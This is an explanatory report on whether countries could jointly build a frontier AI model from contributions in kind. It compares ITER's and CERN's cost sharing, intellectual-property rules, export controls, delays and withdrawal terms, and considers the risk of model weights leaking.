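# Could a multinational consortium build frontier AI from in-kind contributions?

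## What an in-kind consortium is and what a frontier model is made of

An in-kind consortium is a joint project whose members contribute finished parts, equipment, computing time or staff instead of money. Governments have used the arrangement mostly for scientific machines too expensive for one country. The experimental fusion reactor ITER in southern France, the particle-physics laboratory CERN near Geneva and the International Space Station all rely on it heavily, in different ways. Usually, a central organisation integrates the members' contributions and is responsible for the whole project.

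Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and at least one head of a leading AI company have suggested that countries or companies develop advanced AI together in a similar way. The most ambitious proposals would produce a frontier model, an AI model about as capable as the best at the time. The form of members' contributions matters because a member that supplies a part instead of money also controls where, how and when its firms make that part.

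### Paying in cash and paying in kind

In the simplest arrangement, every member pays money into a common budget and the central organisation spends it. The European Southern Observatory, which runs telescopes in Chile, works almost entirely this way. According to the OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), pooled fees let the observatory's management respond quickly when a project's costs rise. ITER's members, by contrast, make 80 to 90 per cent of their contributions in kind.

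Many projects mix the two. The European Spallation Source, a neutron source in Sweden, splits its construction costs between the two host countries (47.5 per cent) and the other members (52.5 per cent). The other members deliver 70 per cent of their share in kind (European Spallation Source, 2024), which works out at about 37 per cent of total construction costs. The facility's managers told the OECD that an overall ratio of 35 per cent was "just about manageable".

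Governments accept the trouble of in-kind contributions mainly because they can spend the money at home. A cash contribution tends to end up in the host country, where the building work and local services are, whereas an in-kind contribution becomes a contract for a domestic manufacturer. The manufacturer also learns from the work, and the OECD lists lasting industrial capacity among the benefits. Planners of the Einstein Telescope, a proposed gravitational-wave detector, prefer in-kind contributions for custom-built, high-tech components that draw on national expertise, according to the telescope's preparatory project (ET-PP, 2025). A member that promises one part also limits its liability to that part, so if another country's component runs over budget, the other country pays for the overrun.

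In-kind contributions appeal for political as much as technical reasons, but they place a burden on whoever assembles the machine. The OECD's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Sustainability of International Research Infrastructures* (2017) describes in-kind offers as a frequent way to bring in more partners, and warns that managing and scheduling them adds risk. Equipment may arrive late or not at all. Any scheme also needs some cash, at least to buy the essential items that no member wants to make.

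### Three countries and one machine

In this invented example, Northland, Westland and Southland agree to build an X-ray source, which consists of a ring of magnets with a vacuum pipe running through them. They value the project at €1,000 million and divide it as follows.

| Member | Part | Credited value | Cash | Time to make the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (host) | Building | €300 million | €150 million | 3 years |
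| Westland | Magnets | €300 million | none | 4 years |
| Southland | Vacuum pipe | €200 million | €50 million | 3 years |

The *credited value* of the magnets is the €300 million that the three countries entered in the project's cost book at the start. If Westland ends up spending €380 million, its credit stays at €300 million and it pays the other €80 million itself. If its firms do the job for €250 million, the credit is still €300 million. *Cost control and management issues of global research infrastructures* (2010), a report by a European Commission expert group, urges partners to agree before they start on a method of valuation and a way to adjust it later.

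*Fair return* is the rule or expectation that a member's industry receives work in proportion to what the member pays. The magnets meet it automatically, since Westland hires its own firms. It is harder to apply to the common cash. Southland put in €50 million of the €200 million, so it will expect its companies to win about a quarter of the contracts, whether or not they are the best bidders. Some projects set a figure in advance. The OECD reports that the large members of the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope in South Africa and Australia, obtained a guarantee that at least 70 per cent of their investment would come back to them as procurement.

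The pipe has to pass through the gap in the magnets. That meeting point is an *interface*, and engineers use the same word for the specification that makes the two parts fit. Suppose the specification is a gap of 60 millimetres and a pipe of 56. If Westland's engineers later narrow the gap to 55 millimetres to get a stronger field, Southland's finished pipe no longer fits. Suppose Southland also insists on making half of the magnets so that its own firms can learn to make them. Magnets from two factories then have to match each other as well as the pipe. The European Commission's experts warned that where political aims and technical needs diverge, a project can acquire unnecessary interfaces, which raise costs and cause delays.

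Assembly takes a year and cannot begin until all three parts are on site. The *critical path*, the chain of tasks in which any delay delays the whole project, is therefore Westland's four years of work on the magnets followed by the year of assembly. Southland can deliver its pipe six months late without delaying the machine, but if Westland is a year late, the machine is too, and Northland has to pay staff to look after the empty hall for another year.

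So payment in kind protects the common budget from Westland's overspending, but Westland's delays still hold up everyone. The budget protection is also incomplete, because the central reserve that the European Commission's group recommended is common money, and managers could use it to deal with defective in-kind parts, among other things.

### What goes into a frontier model

A model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. During training, a program runs text and other data through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. Developers then run more rounds of training, some based on human feedback. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

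*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: computing power (or "compute"), data and algorithms. It also includes the people who combine them. The paper distinguishes hardware, which an owner can keep others from using, from data, algorithms and trained models, which spread easily and which any number of parties can use at once. This distinction matters because an in-kind scheme works best with contributions that a member can price, deliver and, if necessary, withhold.

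Chips and power fit this description well. Even in early 2024, large-scale AI development often took thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that used a great deal of power, according to Sastry and colleagues. A government could hand over a finished data centre or lend a fixed number of GPU-hours (one AI processor running for one hour), and the consortium could price either in its cost book without much argument. A member contributes electricity by hosting the machines. Whether computers in several countries can share one training run is a separate engineering problem.

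One of the usual reasons for paying in kind is much weaker for chips, though. Sastry and colleagues point out that a small number of companies dominate the key steps of chip production. Most members would therefore buy the same foreign product and send much of the money abroad. The building, the grid connection and the operating staff would still be domestic, but a rack of standard processors is nearly the opposite of the custom-built component that the Einstein Telescope's planners have in mind.

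A member can also collect, clean and document a dataset, then deliver it as a finished part. Once its partners have copied the files, the member can't reliably withdraw them, so it has nothing left to withhold if it later falls out with those partners.

Algorithms are harder to classify. The source code that defines a model and its training method can be copied like any other file, but the know-how around it, such as which settings to try first and what to do when a run goes wrong, is largely in people's heads. Neither has an obvious credited value. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, using about as much data and compute as had been available before. An idea like that can be worth more than a data centre, even though it can be written down in a few pages.

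Members can lend engineers to the consortium. The OECD includes personnel among ordinary in-kind contributions, and a cost book can record their salaries. But a salary is a poor measure of what a very good engineer adds to a training run. Engineers on loan also take what they have learned back to their employer, who may see this as the main benefit of the loan, while their hosts may see it as the main risk.

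Evaluation means testing what a model can do and whether it is dangerous. A member could build a set of tests at home and deliver it complete, but running the tests requires access to the model and has to happen again whenever the developers change the model in an important way. A member that contributes evaluation is therefore offering a service that lasts as long as the project does.

The weights are the valuable product that training makes from these ingredients. In ordinary training, each adjustment to the weights depends on the adjustments before it, so no country can make a tenth of the weights at home and ship them for assembly the way Westland ships its magnets. All the weights are formed together on whichever computers run the training.

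### The many meanings of "CERN for AI"

Most public discussion of joint AI development uses the label "CERN for AI", which people have attached to very different plans. Gary Marcus first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, and his *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* (2023) favours a version devoted to safety. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, has used the phrase since 2018 for publicly owned computing infrastructure and research, as its *CERN for AI* sets out. Neither plan necessarily involves building a frontier model.

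The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for a European institution that would develop trustworthy AI. The Centre puts the budget at €35 billion over three years. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single global facility for all frontier training runs, with a separate body to monitor compliance. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* proposes a Multilateral AGI Consortium with a legal monopoly on high-risk AI research. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage prefers to merge the existing frontier efforts into one highly secure project, though he has doubts about whether this is the right overall plan. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he had long hoped that developers would "collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as human-level AI came close (New Savanna,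 *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

The label "CERN for AI" covers proposals as different as a new European competitor and a worldwide monopoly. Darryl Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, complained in 2023 that some proposals were vague and that it was unclear whether the aim was safety or more capable AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* similarly warns that the European Union's own initiative, RAISE, could become "everything and nothing at once" without focus. The label is also misleading about funding. CERN's members pay contributions set by a formula based on national income, so a consortium that relied on donated parts would look more like an ITER for AI.

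### Leaking and stalling

Any version of the consortium that trains a model ends up with a product that can be copied, unlike a reactor or a space station. A country that obtained every drawing of ITER would still have to build a reactor, whereas a thief who obtains a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model. Copying also makes it harder to protect the remaining partners when a member leaves. The European Commission's experts advised projects to write an exit clause for this purpose, which is feasible when the departing member's magnets are already installed. But a member that leaves with a copy of the weights has the whole model, and the others may not be able to tell that it took one.

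A frontier model also loses value quickly. Scientific facilities face a milder form of this problem. Several managers told the OECD for its 2017 report that their greatest challenge was having equipment that was still up to date when operations began. But research facilities often run for decades, and a unique telescope that opens three years late is still unique. A model stops being a frontier model once competitors pass it, which can happen before it is finished. The standard advice for large projects is to freeze the design before construction, and the European Commission's group found that late design changes had been the most significant cause of overruns and delays. An AI consortium that froze its design early, however, might finish on time and still deliver an outdated model.

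Such a consortium can fail in two ways. It leaks if the weights or the methods behind them reach outsiders, or if a member uses them against the rules. It stalls if the model comes too late to matter, or never comes. Precautions against one failure can cause the other, since engineers who are not allowed to look inside a partner's component will need longer to work out why it does not fit.

Existing consortia have had to manage both dangers, and we can examine how they did it by asking four questions. How did the members divide the work? Who was allowed to use the results, and how much could each member see? What did export controls, the laws that require a government licence before certain technology goes to foreigners, permit or delay? When a part was late, who paid and who waited? CERN publishes its science and ITER guarantees every member access to all of the project's intellectual property,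 so their records are mostly useful as evidence about stalling. Partnerships that have to protect secrets, such as those that enrich uranium or build the F-35 fighter, provide better evidence about leaking.

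## How ITER's seven members build one fusion machine from parts made at home

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, could be a practical source of energy. Its central machine is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped steel chamber surrounded by magnets. The magnets hold plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, away from the walls so that its atomic nuclei can fuse. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the project's treaty in Paris in November 2006. Few large projects depend as heavily on in-kind contributions, so ITER is a good test of how such contributions affect a schedule.

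### How the members divide the work

The European Union, as host, covers five elevenths of the construction cost (about 45 per cent), and the other six members cover one eleventh each (about 9 per cent), according to a lecture at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). The ITER Organization, the project's central organisation, explains in *ITER Members* that the members deliver most of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings.

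Even so, the project needs a lot of cash. For 2023 the ITER Organization recorded €541 million in cash contributions and only €82 million in kind. Cash pays for the central staff and assembly, which continues after most of the factories have finished their parts.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), a treaty published in the Official Journal of the European Union, leaves the largest decisions to a Council in which every member has a seat. Any member can block a change to the total budget or the cost shares, because these changes need a unanimous vote. If the members fail to agree on the annual budget, the Council can settle it by weighted vote, but it can reassign a part from one member to another only with the consent of the members concerned.

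Each member works through its own *domestic agency*, a separate legal body that hires manufacturers and delivers the parts they make. The director-general of the ITER Organization is responsible for the quality of those parts but has no direct authority over the people who order them.

### From the cost book to the crane

The vacuum vessel, for example, is a steel chamber made of nine sectors shaped roughly like orange segments. Europe makes five and South Korea four, according to Radiocor's *Nucleare*, an Italian news agency report.

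Before manufacturing began, negotiators gave each part a credited value in ITER Units of Account, an artificial currency in which one unit stands for 1,000 US dollars at January 1989 prices. This let them compare work in Europe with work in Korea without arguing about exchange rates or inflation.

The ITER Organization and the domestic agency then signed a *procurement arrangement*, a contract-like agreement that sets out the technical specification, the schedule and the milestones at which the agency earns credit. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy in Barcelona, has a 2026 budget of about €1.09 billion (*Budget 2026*). It worked with Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto on Europe's sectors of the vacuum vessel, the last of which reached the site by early October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

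As host, Europe also transports every member's components from the port of Marseille to the site. The ITER Organization inspects what arrives, and the director-general formally accepts the task as complete. Workers then enclose the sector in a thermal shield and attach two large D-shaped magnets, the toroidal field coils, to form a module more than 16 metres tall.

In November 2026 the crew lowered the seventh module, which contains a European sector, into the gap between two modules that contain Korean ones. The clearance at the sides fell to 48 millimetres, and the crew will use special tables to set the final position to within half a millimetre, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

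### Why several members make the same part

One experienced manufacturer could probably have made all nine sectors more consistently than two groups of firms on different continents. But each member was also paying for its own companies to learn to build the difficult parts, because it expected fusion power plants to follow ITER.

The members divided up even the work on the superconducting magnets. Six of the seven made superconducting wire for the toroidal field coils, and Japan and Europe turned it into finished coils. Russia supplied one of the six ring-shaped coils that circle the machine horizontally, and the United States supplies the central solenoid, the magnet in the middle. Inspenet reported that the members had finished all the toroidal and ring-shaped coils by 2024.

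Each division like this makes the interfaces harder to manage. A sector has to match its neighbours, its thermal shield and its coils, which may come from three different domestic agencies. Two factories working from identical drawings can still produce different shapes, because welding shrinks and warps steel, and different methods warp it differently.

In 2022 the ITER Organization announced two serious defects. The edges of several vessel sectors deviated from the design, which would have made them hard to weld together. Cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked because chlorine residues had corroded the steel. The crew later had to lift out a module it had already installed. Repairs to the sectors and shields were still in progress in 2024.

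The misshapen sectors all came from Korea, one of the two members that shared the work on the vessel, and a single supplier could have made the same mistake. The defects are better evidence of a weakness in inspection and acceptance than of a problem with dividing the work, since one of the sectors was already in the pit before the ITER Organization decided to repair it. Joining the sectors also remains difficult. In its report on 2024, the ITER Organization (2025) said it had rethought the welding method to reduce shrinkage.

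### What members may see and use

The treaty's annex on intellectual property distinguishes *background* intellectual property, which dates from before the treaty or comes from work outside the project, from *generated* intellectual property, which comes from ITER work. A member owns what its agency or firms generate, subject to their national law, and the ITER Organization owns what its staff generate, including staff on loan from members.

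Ownership matters less than the licences owners must grant. The table gives the rules for intellectual property that a member's agency or firms supply. The rules on background property apply mainly when ITER needs that property for construction, operation or repair.

| Type | ITER Organization | Other members' public fusion research | Other members' commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free licence | Free licence | Licence on terms as good as any outsider gets |
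| Background, not confidential | Free licence | Free licence | Best efforts to offer the component or a licence |
| Background know-how and trade secrets | Free licence to build, run and repair ITER | Best efforts to sell a licence or the finished item | Best efforts to offer the component or a licence |

ITER's guarantee of access therefore has an important exception for secret processes that suppliers already had. If a Japanese firm uses such a process to make a part for ITER, the ITER Organization can learn as much as it needs to run and repair the part, under a confidentiality agreement. But a Korean laboratory that wants the same technology for its own research may only get an offer to buy a finished part. The definition of intellectual property also covers know-how only if it is written down, so it leaves out much of what an experienced welder knows.

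The ITER Agreement also requires members to use anything they generate or receive through the project only for peaceful purposes, and they may not pass it to outsiders for weapons or other non-peaceful uses. These limits don't apply to technology a member developed independently. The members promise to consult one another about problems, but the treaty gives them no right to inspect each other's factories for misuse.

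Nothing in the ITER treaty obliges a member to transfer material, equipment or technology in breach of its own export laws. A member's licensing office can therefore hold up a part that ITER can't run without, and the member will not have breached the treaty. The seven governments have such different alliances that they probably wouldn't have signed on any other terms.

### How 2016 became 2035

When the members signed the treaty, they expected ITER to start operating in 2016, according to the European Commission's CORDIS news item *ITER parties sign agreement*. They were soon aiming for *first plasma*, a brief initial test of the machine, in 2018.

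Under the treaty, the Council appoints an independent assessor of the project's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, led the 2013 assessment. His team criticised slow decisions and poor cooperation between the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies, and it urged the Council to bring in a new director-general quickly. These problems were largely structural. The ITER Organization was responsible for the whole machine, while the agencies held the money and the contracts and answered to their own governments.

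Bernard Bigot became director-general in 2015. In 2016, the Council adopted a new schedule that set first plasma for 2025. The pandemic and the defects of 2022 then made that date impossible to meet.

Bigot's successor, Pietro Barabaschi, presented another schedule, Baseline 2024, in June 2024. Nuclear Engineering International reported that it plans for fusion with deuterium, a form of hydrogen, in 2035. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the mixture that would produce large amounts of power, come later. In November 2024, the Council endorsed the overall approach but asked for more work on risks and costs, according to the ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council* (2024).

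The change from 2025 to 2035 overstates the delay because the dates refer to different events. First plasma in 2025 would have been a short test of an incomplete machine, whereas the new plan begins with research on a more complete one. The project is still more than fifteen years behind what was expected in 2006.

The delays have also used up much of the treaty's term. The treaty came into force in October 2007 for 35 years, and the Council can extend it by at most ten, to 2052. The members planned twenty years of experiments. Starting in 2035, these would run until 2055, not counting the time the treaty reserves for shutting the machine down. Unless the members amend the treaty, they will lose several years of research.

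Progress since 2024 has been much better. The project was slightly ahead of its new schedule and under its expected cost in both 2024 and 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). By the end of November 2026, seven of the nine modules were in place, about six months early, and Voltgrid News expects the other two by spring or early summer 2027. However, the new schedule is only two years old, which makes it easier to keep to than one from 2006, and the hard work of welding the vessel together is still to come. Some of the hardware is also far from finished. US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) put the American share of the work at just over 54 per cent complete in February, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) gives December 2035 as the expected completion date for American hardware.

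### Who paid for the delays

The treaty has no penalty for late delivery. When a part is late, the member making it covers its own overspending, but all the members have to pay the central staff and assembly contractors for longer. If that shared bill came to €110 million and the members split it in the usual proportions, Europe would pay €50 million and each of the other six €10 million, whoever had caused the delay.

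Europe has paid the most because it has the largest share and supplies the buildings. In 2006 the members expected construction to cost €5 billion in total. By 2010 Europe's own bill had risen from a planned €2.7 billion to €7.2 billion, and the European Commission asked EU governments for support (EUbusiness, *Commission puts ITER funding in spotlight*, 2010). In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, 2026).

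Nobody has an equally clear figure for the whole project. The trade news service NucNet gives €22 billion, less than the auditors' figure for Europe alone, although Europe carries under half of the cost. The two estimates presumably use different price years and count different things. Payment in kind makes them hard to reconcile, because the shared accounts record each part's credited value, and only the member that made the part knows what it spent.

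Design changes caused a different kind of dispute. If the ITER Organization altered a specification after a domestic agency had signed a contract, the agency faced a bill for a change it hadn't requested, so it had good reason to resist. From 2015 the project had a reserve fund that the director-general could use to pay for such changes. This gave agencies one less reason for disputes that kept the other members waiting, though it couldn't speed up manufacturing.

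Members have also cut their payments. The US Congress removed nearly all of the money for ITER from the 2008 budget. The United States then cut its contribution from $105 million to $50 million in 2017 and from $120 million to $63 million in 2018, according to Space Daily's *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts*. Bigot went to Washington to ask officials to restore the money. The United States stayed in the project, and by the 2024 budget year Congress was providing $240 million.

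A similar problem arose in 2026, this time with several members. In June the Council agreed to plan for a cash shortfall of about €170 million a year, roughly 20 per cent of annual income, according to Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from three EU staff unions. The unions attribute the gap to lower cash contributions from several members in 2026–2028, but don't name them. The ITER Organization planned to cut 6 to 8 per cent of staff positions and postpone work on about twenty systems, mostly work whose postponement it did not expect to delay the start of research.

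The unions oppose the job cuts and have an interest in describing them as harshly as possible. But the letter quotes internal messages and gives specific dates and figures. The Council's public statement after the same meeting, *38th ITER Council Meeting* (ITER Organization, 2026), praised the project's progress and did not mention a shortfall.

The unions also report that Europe asked in November 2025 for an account of unspent contingency money. One member could thus suspect the central organisation of holding too much cash only months before it ran short. It is unsurprising that members would cut cash first, because cancelling a component takes work away from a government's own companies, while paying less into the common budget mostly causes problems in France.

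### Russia and the rules on leaving

The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia has stayed in ITER throughout its full-scale war against Ukraine. Russia's 200-tonne ring-shaped coil was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022 but did not leave until the start of November. According to an AFP report in Expatica, sanctions delayed the departure by barring Russian ships from European ports, although the project itself was technically exempt. Leonid Khimchenko, a senior scientist at Russia's ITER centre, told AFP that the tokamak would not work without the coil.

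Deliveries have continued since then. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, plans to supply the last two of four test rigs by the end of 2029, according to its *Getting Ready for Tests at ITER*. Russia's science minister visited the site in July 2026.

European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) criticises ITER as a sanctions exception that gives Russia access to technology and materials with possible military uses. The peaceful-use clause prohibits such uses, but the treaty gives the other members no way to check what Russian institutes do with what they learn. The other members also have a practical reason to keep Russia in, because replacing its parts would take years and nobody has offered to pay for that.

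Since October 2017, ten years after the treaty took effect, any member except the host has been able to withdraw. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the year of notice. The departing member still owes its full contribution to construction, and if it leaves once ITER is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling the machine. Both the departing member and the remaining members keep their existing licences to use the project's intellectual property.

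On paper, then, a member saves very little by leaving during construction, but the obligation is hard to enforce. The treaty provides for consultation and mediation, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. A government that wants to spend less can stay in and pay late, as the United States did, and keep its vote and its access to the results.

### The case for spreading know-how

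When people complain about ITER's schedule, its supporters reasonably reply that the members wanted to prepare their own industries for the power plants that might follow, as well as to build a machine. The ITER Organization gives this as the reason for contributing in kind. On this view, some of the duplication is training, and it's unfair to count it all as waste.

Some evidence suggests that the training worked. Luca Tosto, who heads Walter Tosto, said the company would keep the skills it gained from making vessel sectors. The ITER Organization's deputy director-general, Alain Bécoulet, told Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in July 2026 that China had started with limited technology and experience and now had a leading role in fusion. A Chinese-led group is assembling the tokamak, and Bécoulet said it had worked faster and at lower cost than expected. Both men had reasons to be complimentary,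 and Bécoulet also credited China's heavy spending and training at home, so the progress didn't all come from ITER. Still, China has clearly learned a good deal if its firms can assemble a tokamak.

The schedule weakens the argument in two ways. A company that made a sector in the 2010s will keep its skills only if someone orders another one before its engineers retire, and each year of delay makes that less likely. Members with large national programmes also have less reason to wait. China is building a smaller tokamak called BEST, which Bécoulet described as technically very similar to ITER. The ITER Organization has agreed to help bring BEST into operation so that its staff can try out procedures there before using them in France. If BEST runs first, ITER's staff will be learning from a member's national project, and the spread of know-how will have helped make ITER less necessary.

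An AI consortium could justify in-kind contributions the same way, but the know-how its engineers took home could also count as a leak.

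## How CERN combines cash with detectors and computing given in kind

CERN makes protons collide at almost the speed of light, and building-sized detectors record the collisions so that physicists can study what comes out. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is a ring 27 kilometres around. People often cite CERN as a model of pooled effort. It combines two quite different structures. The laboratory runs the accelerators, and its 25 member states pay for them mainly in cash. Separate collaborations of universities and institutes build the detectors and supply most of the parts in kind. Governments also lend computing to the experiments through a shared network, the closest precedent for a consortium that wants to pool compute.

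### One budget and one management

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) ties each member's payment to its average national income over three years. Out of a total budget of more than 1.2 billion Swiss francs, Germany pays the most, about €220 million a year, and Switzerland pays about 40 million francs, according to heise online's *CERN*.

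Each member has one vote in the Council, regardless of how much it pays. The Council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority and appoints the director-general, whose staff may not take instructions from any government. Unlike the ITER Organization, CERN orders most of its accelerator itself. If CERN changes the design of a magnet, it has to renegotiate with a supplier, which is usually easier than renegotiating with a government.

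Members still expect their industries to benefit. According to CERN's *Partnerships*, the procurement office looks for the lowest overall cost while ensuring "balanced industrial return". This constrains how CERN spends a common budget, but it doesn't entitle any country to make a particular part.

The Convention is also stricter than ITER's treaty about members that fall behind. A member loses its vote once its arrears exceed its contributions for the current year and the one before combined. Two thirds of the members can expel one that fails to meet its obligations. A country that joins late must pay something towards what the others have already built, so it gains less by waiting for them to take the early risks.

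### Detectors built by agreement

A detector begins as a proposal from a group of institutes. Under CERN's general conditions for experiments (CERN, 2008), a scientific committee reviews the proposal and the Research Board decides whether to approve it. Technical design reports then describe the instrument, and a memorandum of understanding sets out the detailed arrangements among the partners.

Some contributions have been unusual. CMS, one of the two largest LHC detectors, measures the energy of particles with a calorimeter that has parts made from more than a million brass shell casings. The casings came from the Soviet Navy's Second World War stocks, and CERN received the finished parts in 2002 and 2003, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

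These memoranda are not legally binding. CERN (2014) acknowledges this in a revised memorandum for running a detector, adding that the experiment's success depends on everyone keeping to it. A Resources Review Board endorses the running budget each year. An institute that breaks its promise won't be taken to court, but its physicists joined to work with the data and presumably don't want to let down the colleagues who control access to it.

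Late parts are also less of a problem for a detector than for an accelerator. A tracker can still record collisions with some modules missing, but a beam can't circulate in a ring with a gap in it. In May 2026 the CMS team was building incomplete modules for its new tracker because of a problem with one electronic component, according to a status report by Nahn (2026).

### What openness solves

Under the Convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or make them "generally available". CERN therefore avoids most of the questions about secrecy that a consortium would otherwise have to settle. It has little need for ITER's detailed distinctions between kinds of intellectual property, and a partner that leaves takes little knowledge that isn't already public.

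Openness also makes export controls less of a problem, because these laws generally exempt published information and basic research. They still apply to equipment and unpublished designs. Chips that survive the radiation inside a detector, for example, may also be useful in satellites and missiles, so a manufacturer may need a licence to ship them even to a physics experiment. The Convention also lets a member withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security interests. This is similar to ITER's exception for national export laws, but it matters less at CERN because so much of the work is public.

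The ban on military work applies to CERN itself, not to people who read its papers. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, north of Moscow, instead declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). It is hard to see how anyone could enforce that rule on published physics. An AI consortium that published its model weights would have the same difficulty, and weights are much easier to misuse than published physics.

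### The American magnets that broke

Countries that are not members of CERN also supplied parts of the LHC. Russia's contributions to the accelerator began with a protocol in 1996 and grew under an extension in 2002, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*. The United States agreed in 1997 to take part. Fermilab, a US government laboratory near Chicago, assembled the *inner triplets*, groups of three magnets that focus the beams just before they collide.

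On 27 March 2007, engineers were pressure-testing a triplet of magnets in the tunnel when the supports holding one magnet's cold core inside its outer metal jacket broke. Fermilab acknowledged that the design of the supports could not withstand the lengthwise force in the test. Physics World reported that Fermilab had tested the magnets only one at a time before shipping them, and that this force never develops in a single magnet. Those tests could not have revealed the mistake because the force appeared only when the magnets were joined.

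CERN and Fermilab investigated the cause together and checked the other American components for similar problems. Eighteen sets of supports needed repair, according to Fermilab's *Preparations for Magnet Repairs Proceed*. Engineers from the two laboratories worked on a solution with colleagues from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and KEK in Japan. They fitted sets of four metal cartridges between the cold core and the surrounding vessel to carry the load. CERN's *Triplets pass their pressure test* announced that all the triplets were repaired and back in position by late summer.

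All four laboratories gave their engineers' time to the repair, whoever paid for the metal, so the laboratory that had supplied the faulty part did not have to fix it alone. The repair took only about five months, presumably in part because nobody had to keep the magnets' design secret from the foreign engineers helping to fix them.

### An overrun and an accident

CERN's cash system had already faced a serious test in 2001, when it emerged that the LHC would cost 30 per cent more than planned and was behind schedule. A review committee recommended moving the start from 2005 to 2007, Physics World reported.

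Unlike an overrun on one of ITER's in-kind parts, CERN's overrun appeared in a single budget that every member could see. Under the Convention, the Council can demand revised estimates from the director-general, and a finance committee with a representative from each member can authorise transfers between budget headings. But unless the Council votes for more money, the laboratory has to take longer or cut other work.

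The LHC circulated its first beams in September 2008. Soon afterwards, a badly soldered electrical connection failed, and six tons of liquid helium leaked out. A preliminary report in October estimated that as many as 29 magnets would need replacing, according to Discover's *LHC's Repairs Will Cost More and Take Even Longer Than Hoped*. The machine did not produce its first collisions until 2009. CERN was responsible for the whole accelerator, so it could start repairs without first establishing which member was at fault, and cash funding gave it the authority and budget to carry them out.

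### Pooling computers in more than 40 countries

The LHC produces far more data than CERN's own data centre could process. Research agencies around the world buy and run computers in their own countries and make them available to the experiments through the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid. CERN could instead have asked its members for cash to build a larger centre. In June 2026 the Grid had more than 140 sites in over 40 countries, according to *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC* (Litmaath, 2026). In 2023 it had over a million processor cores and more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage, under 66 memoranda of understanding, according to the collaboration that runs it (WLCG, 2023).

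The sites belong to tiers with different duties. The table's tier definitions come from an early draft of the agreement, LCG Collaboration's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2004), and its 2017 shares of pledged processing power come from Bird's *WLCG Resources* (2017).

| Tier | Who runs it | Main work | Share of processing, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CERN | Records the raw data and distributes it | 23% |
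| 1 | Large regional centres | Keep data for the long term, process it and support smaller sites | 34% |
| 2 | Institutes or groups of them | Mainly simulate collisions | 43% |

A Tier 1 centre has to provide support around the clock and keep its data accessible for the lifetime of the LHC. A Tier 2 centre makes weaker commitments and doesn't have to promise a fast response when something crashes, so a small university can contribute without the staff of a national laboratory. This arrangement also means CERN supplied less than a quarter of the processing power for its own experiments.

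Pledges follow a yearly cycle. For computing in 2027, the process Bird describes would run roughly like this:

1. In spring 2026, a Computing Resources Scrutiny Group reviews what each experiment has asked for. Its members are experts from several countries, and those who wrote the *Autumn 2023 Report of the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group* came from nine countries or regions as well as CERN. The review happens this early because buying equipment on such a scale takes about a year.
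2. By 14 September, the sites enter their pledges, a deadline that appears in the 2026 minutes of the WLCG (2026) management board.
3. In the autumn, a review board on which every funding agency has a vote approves the requests and compares them with the pledges.

The scrutiny group advises on how much computing the experiments need, but it doesn't negotiate with the sites that supply it. It helps to have a third party check the request before bargaining begins, because physicists have an incentive to ask for too much and agencies to offer too little.

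The Grid's planners originally wanted to look three to five years ahead, but Bird reports that this proved impractical because the experiments could not predict their needs and the agencies would not discuss future budgets. Annual pledges can work for a physics experiment, but a consortium that had to build a large data centre and connect it to power would need much longer commitments.

### When a site misses its pledge

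If the pledges don't cover the approved requests, the review board first asks the agencies for more, though there is no fine if they don't provide it. If there is still a gap, the board refers the matter to the scientific committee that oversees the LHC experiments, which can tell them to scale down their requests or put them in order of priority. The risk register of the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) lists the same remedy for a general shortage of money, with the accepted risk that some physics might be late or might not happen at all.

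The 2004 draft would have credited each site with the resources it actually made available, regardless of its pledge, and reported what the same service would have cost at CERN. An AI consortium could use a similar rule to value GPU-hours. A member that promised ten million GPU-hours and made eight million available would get credit for eight million, at a common price.

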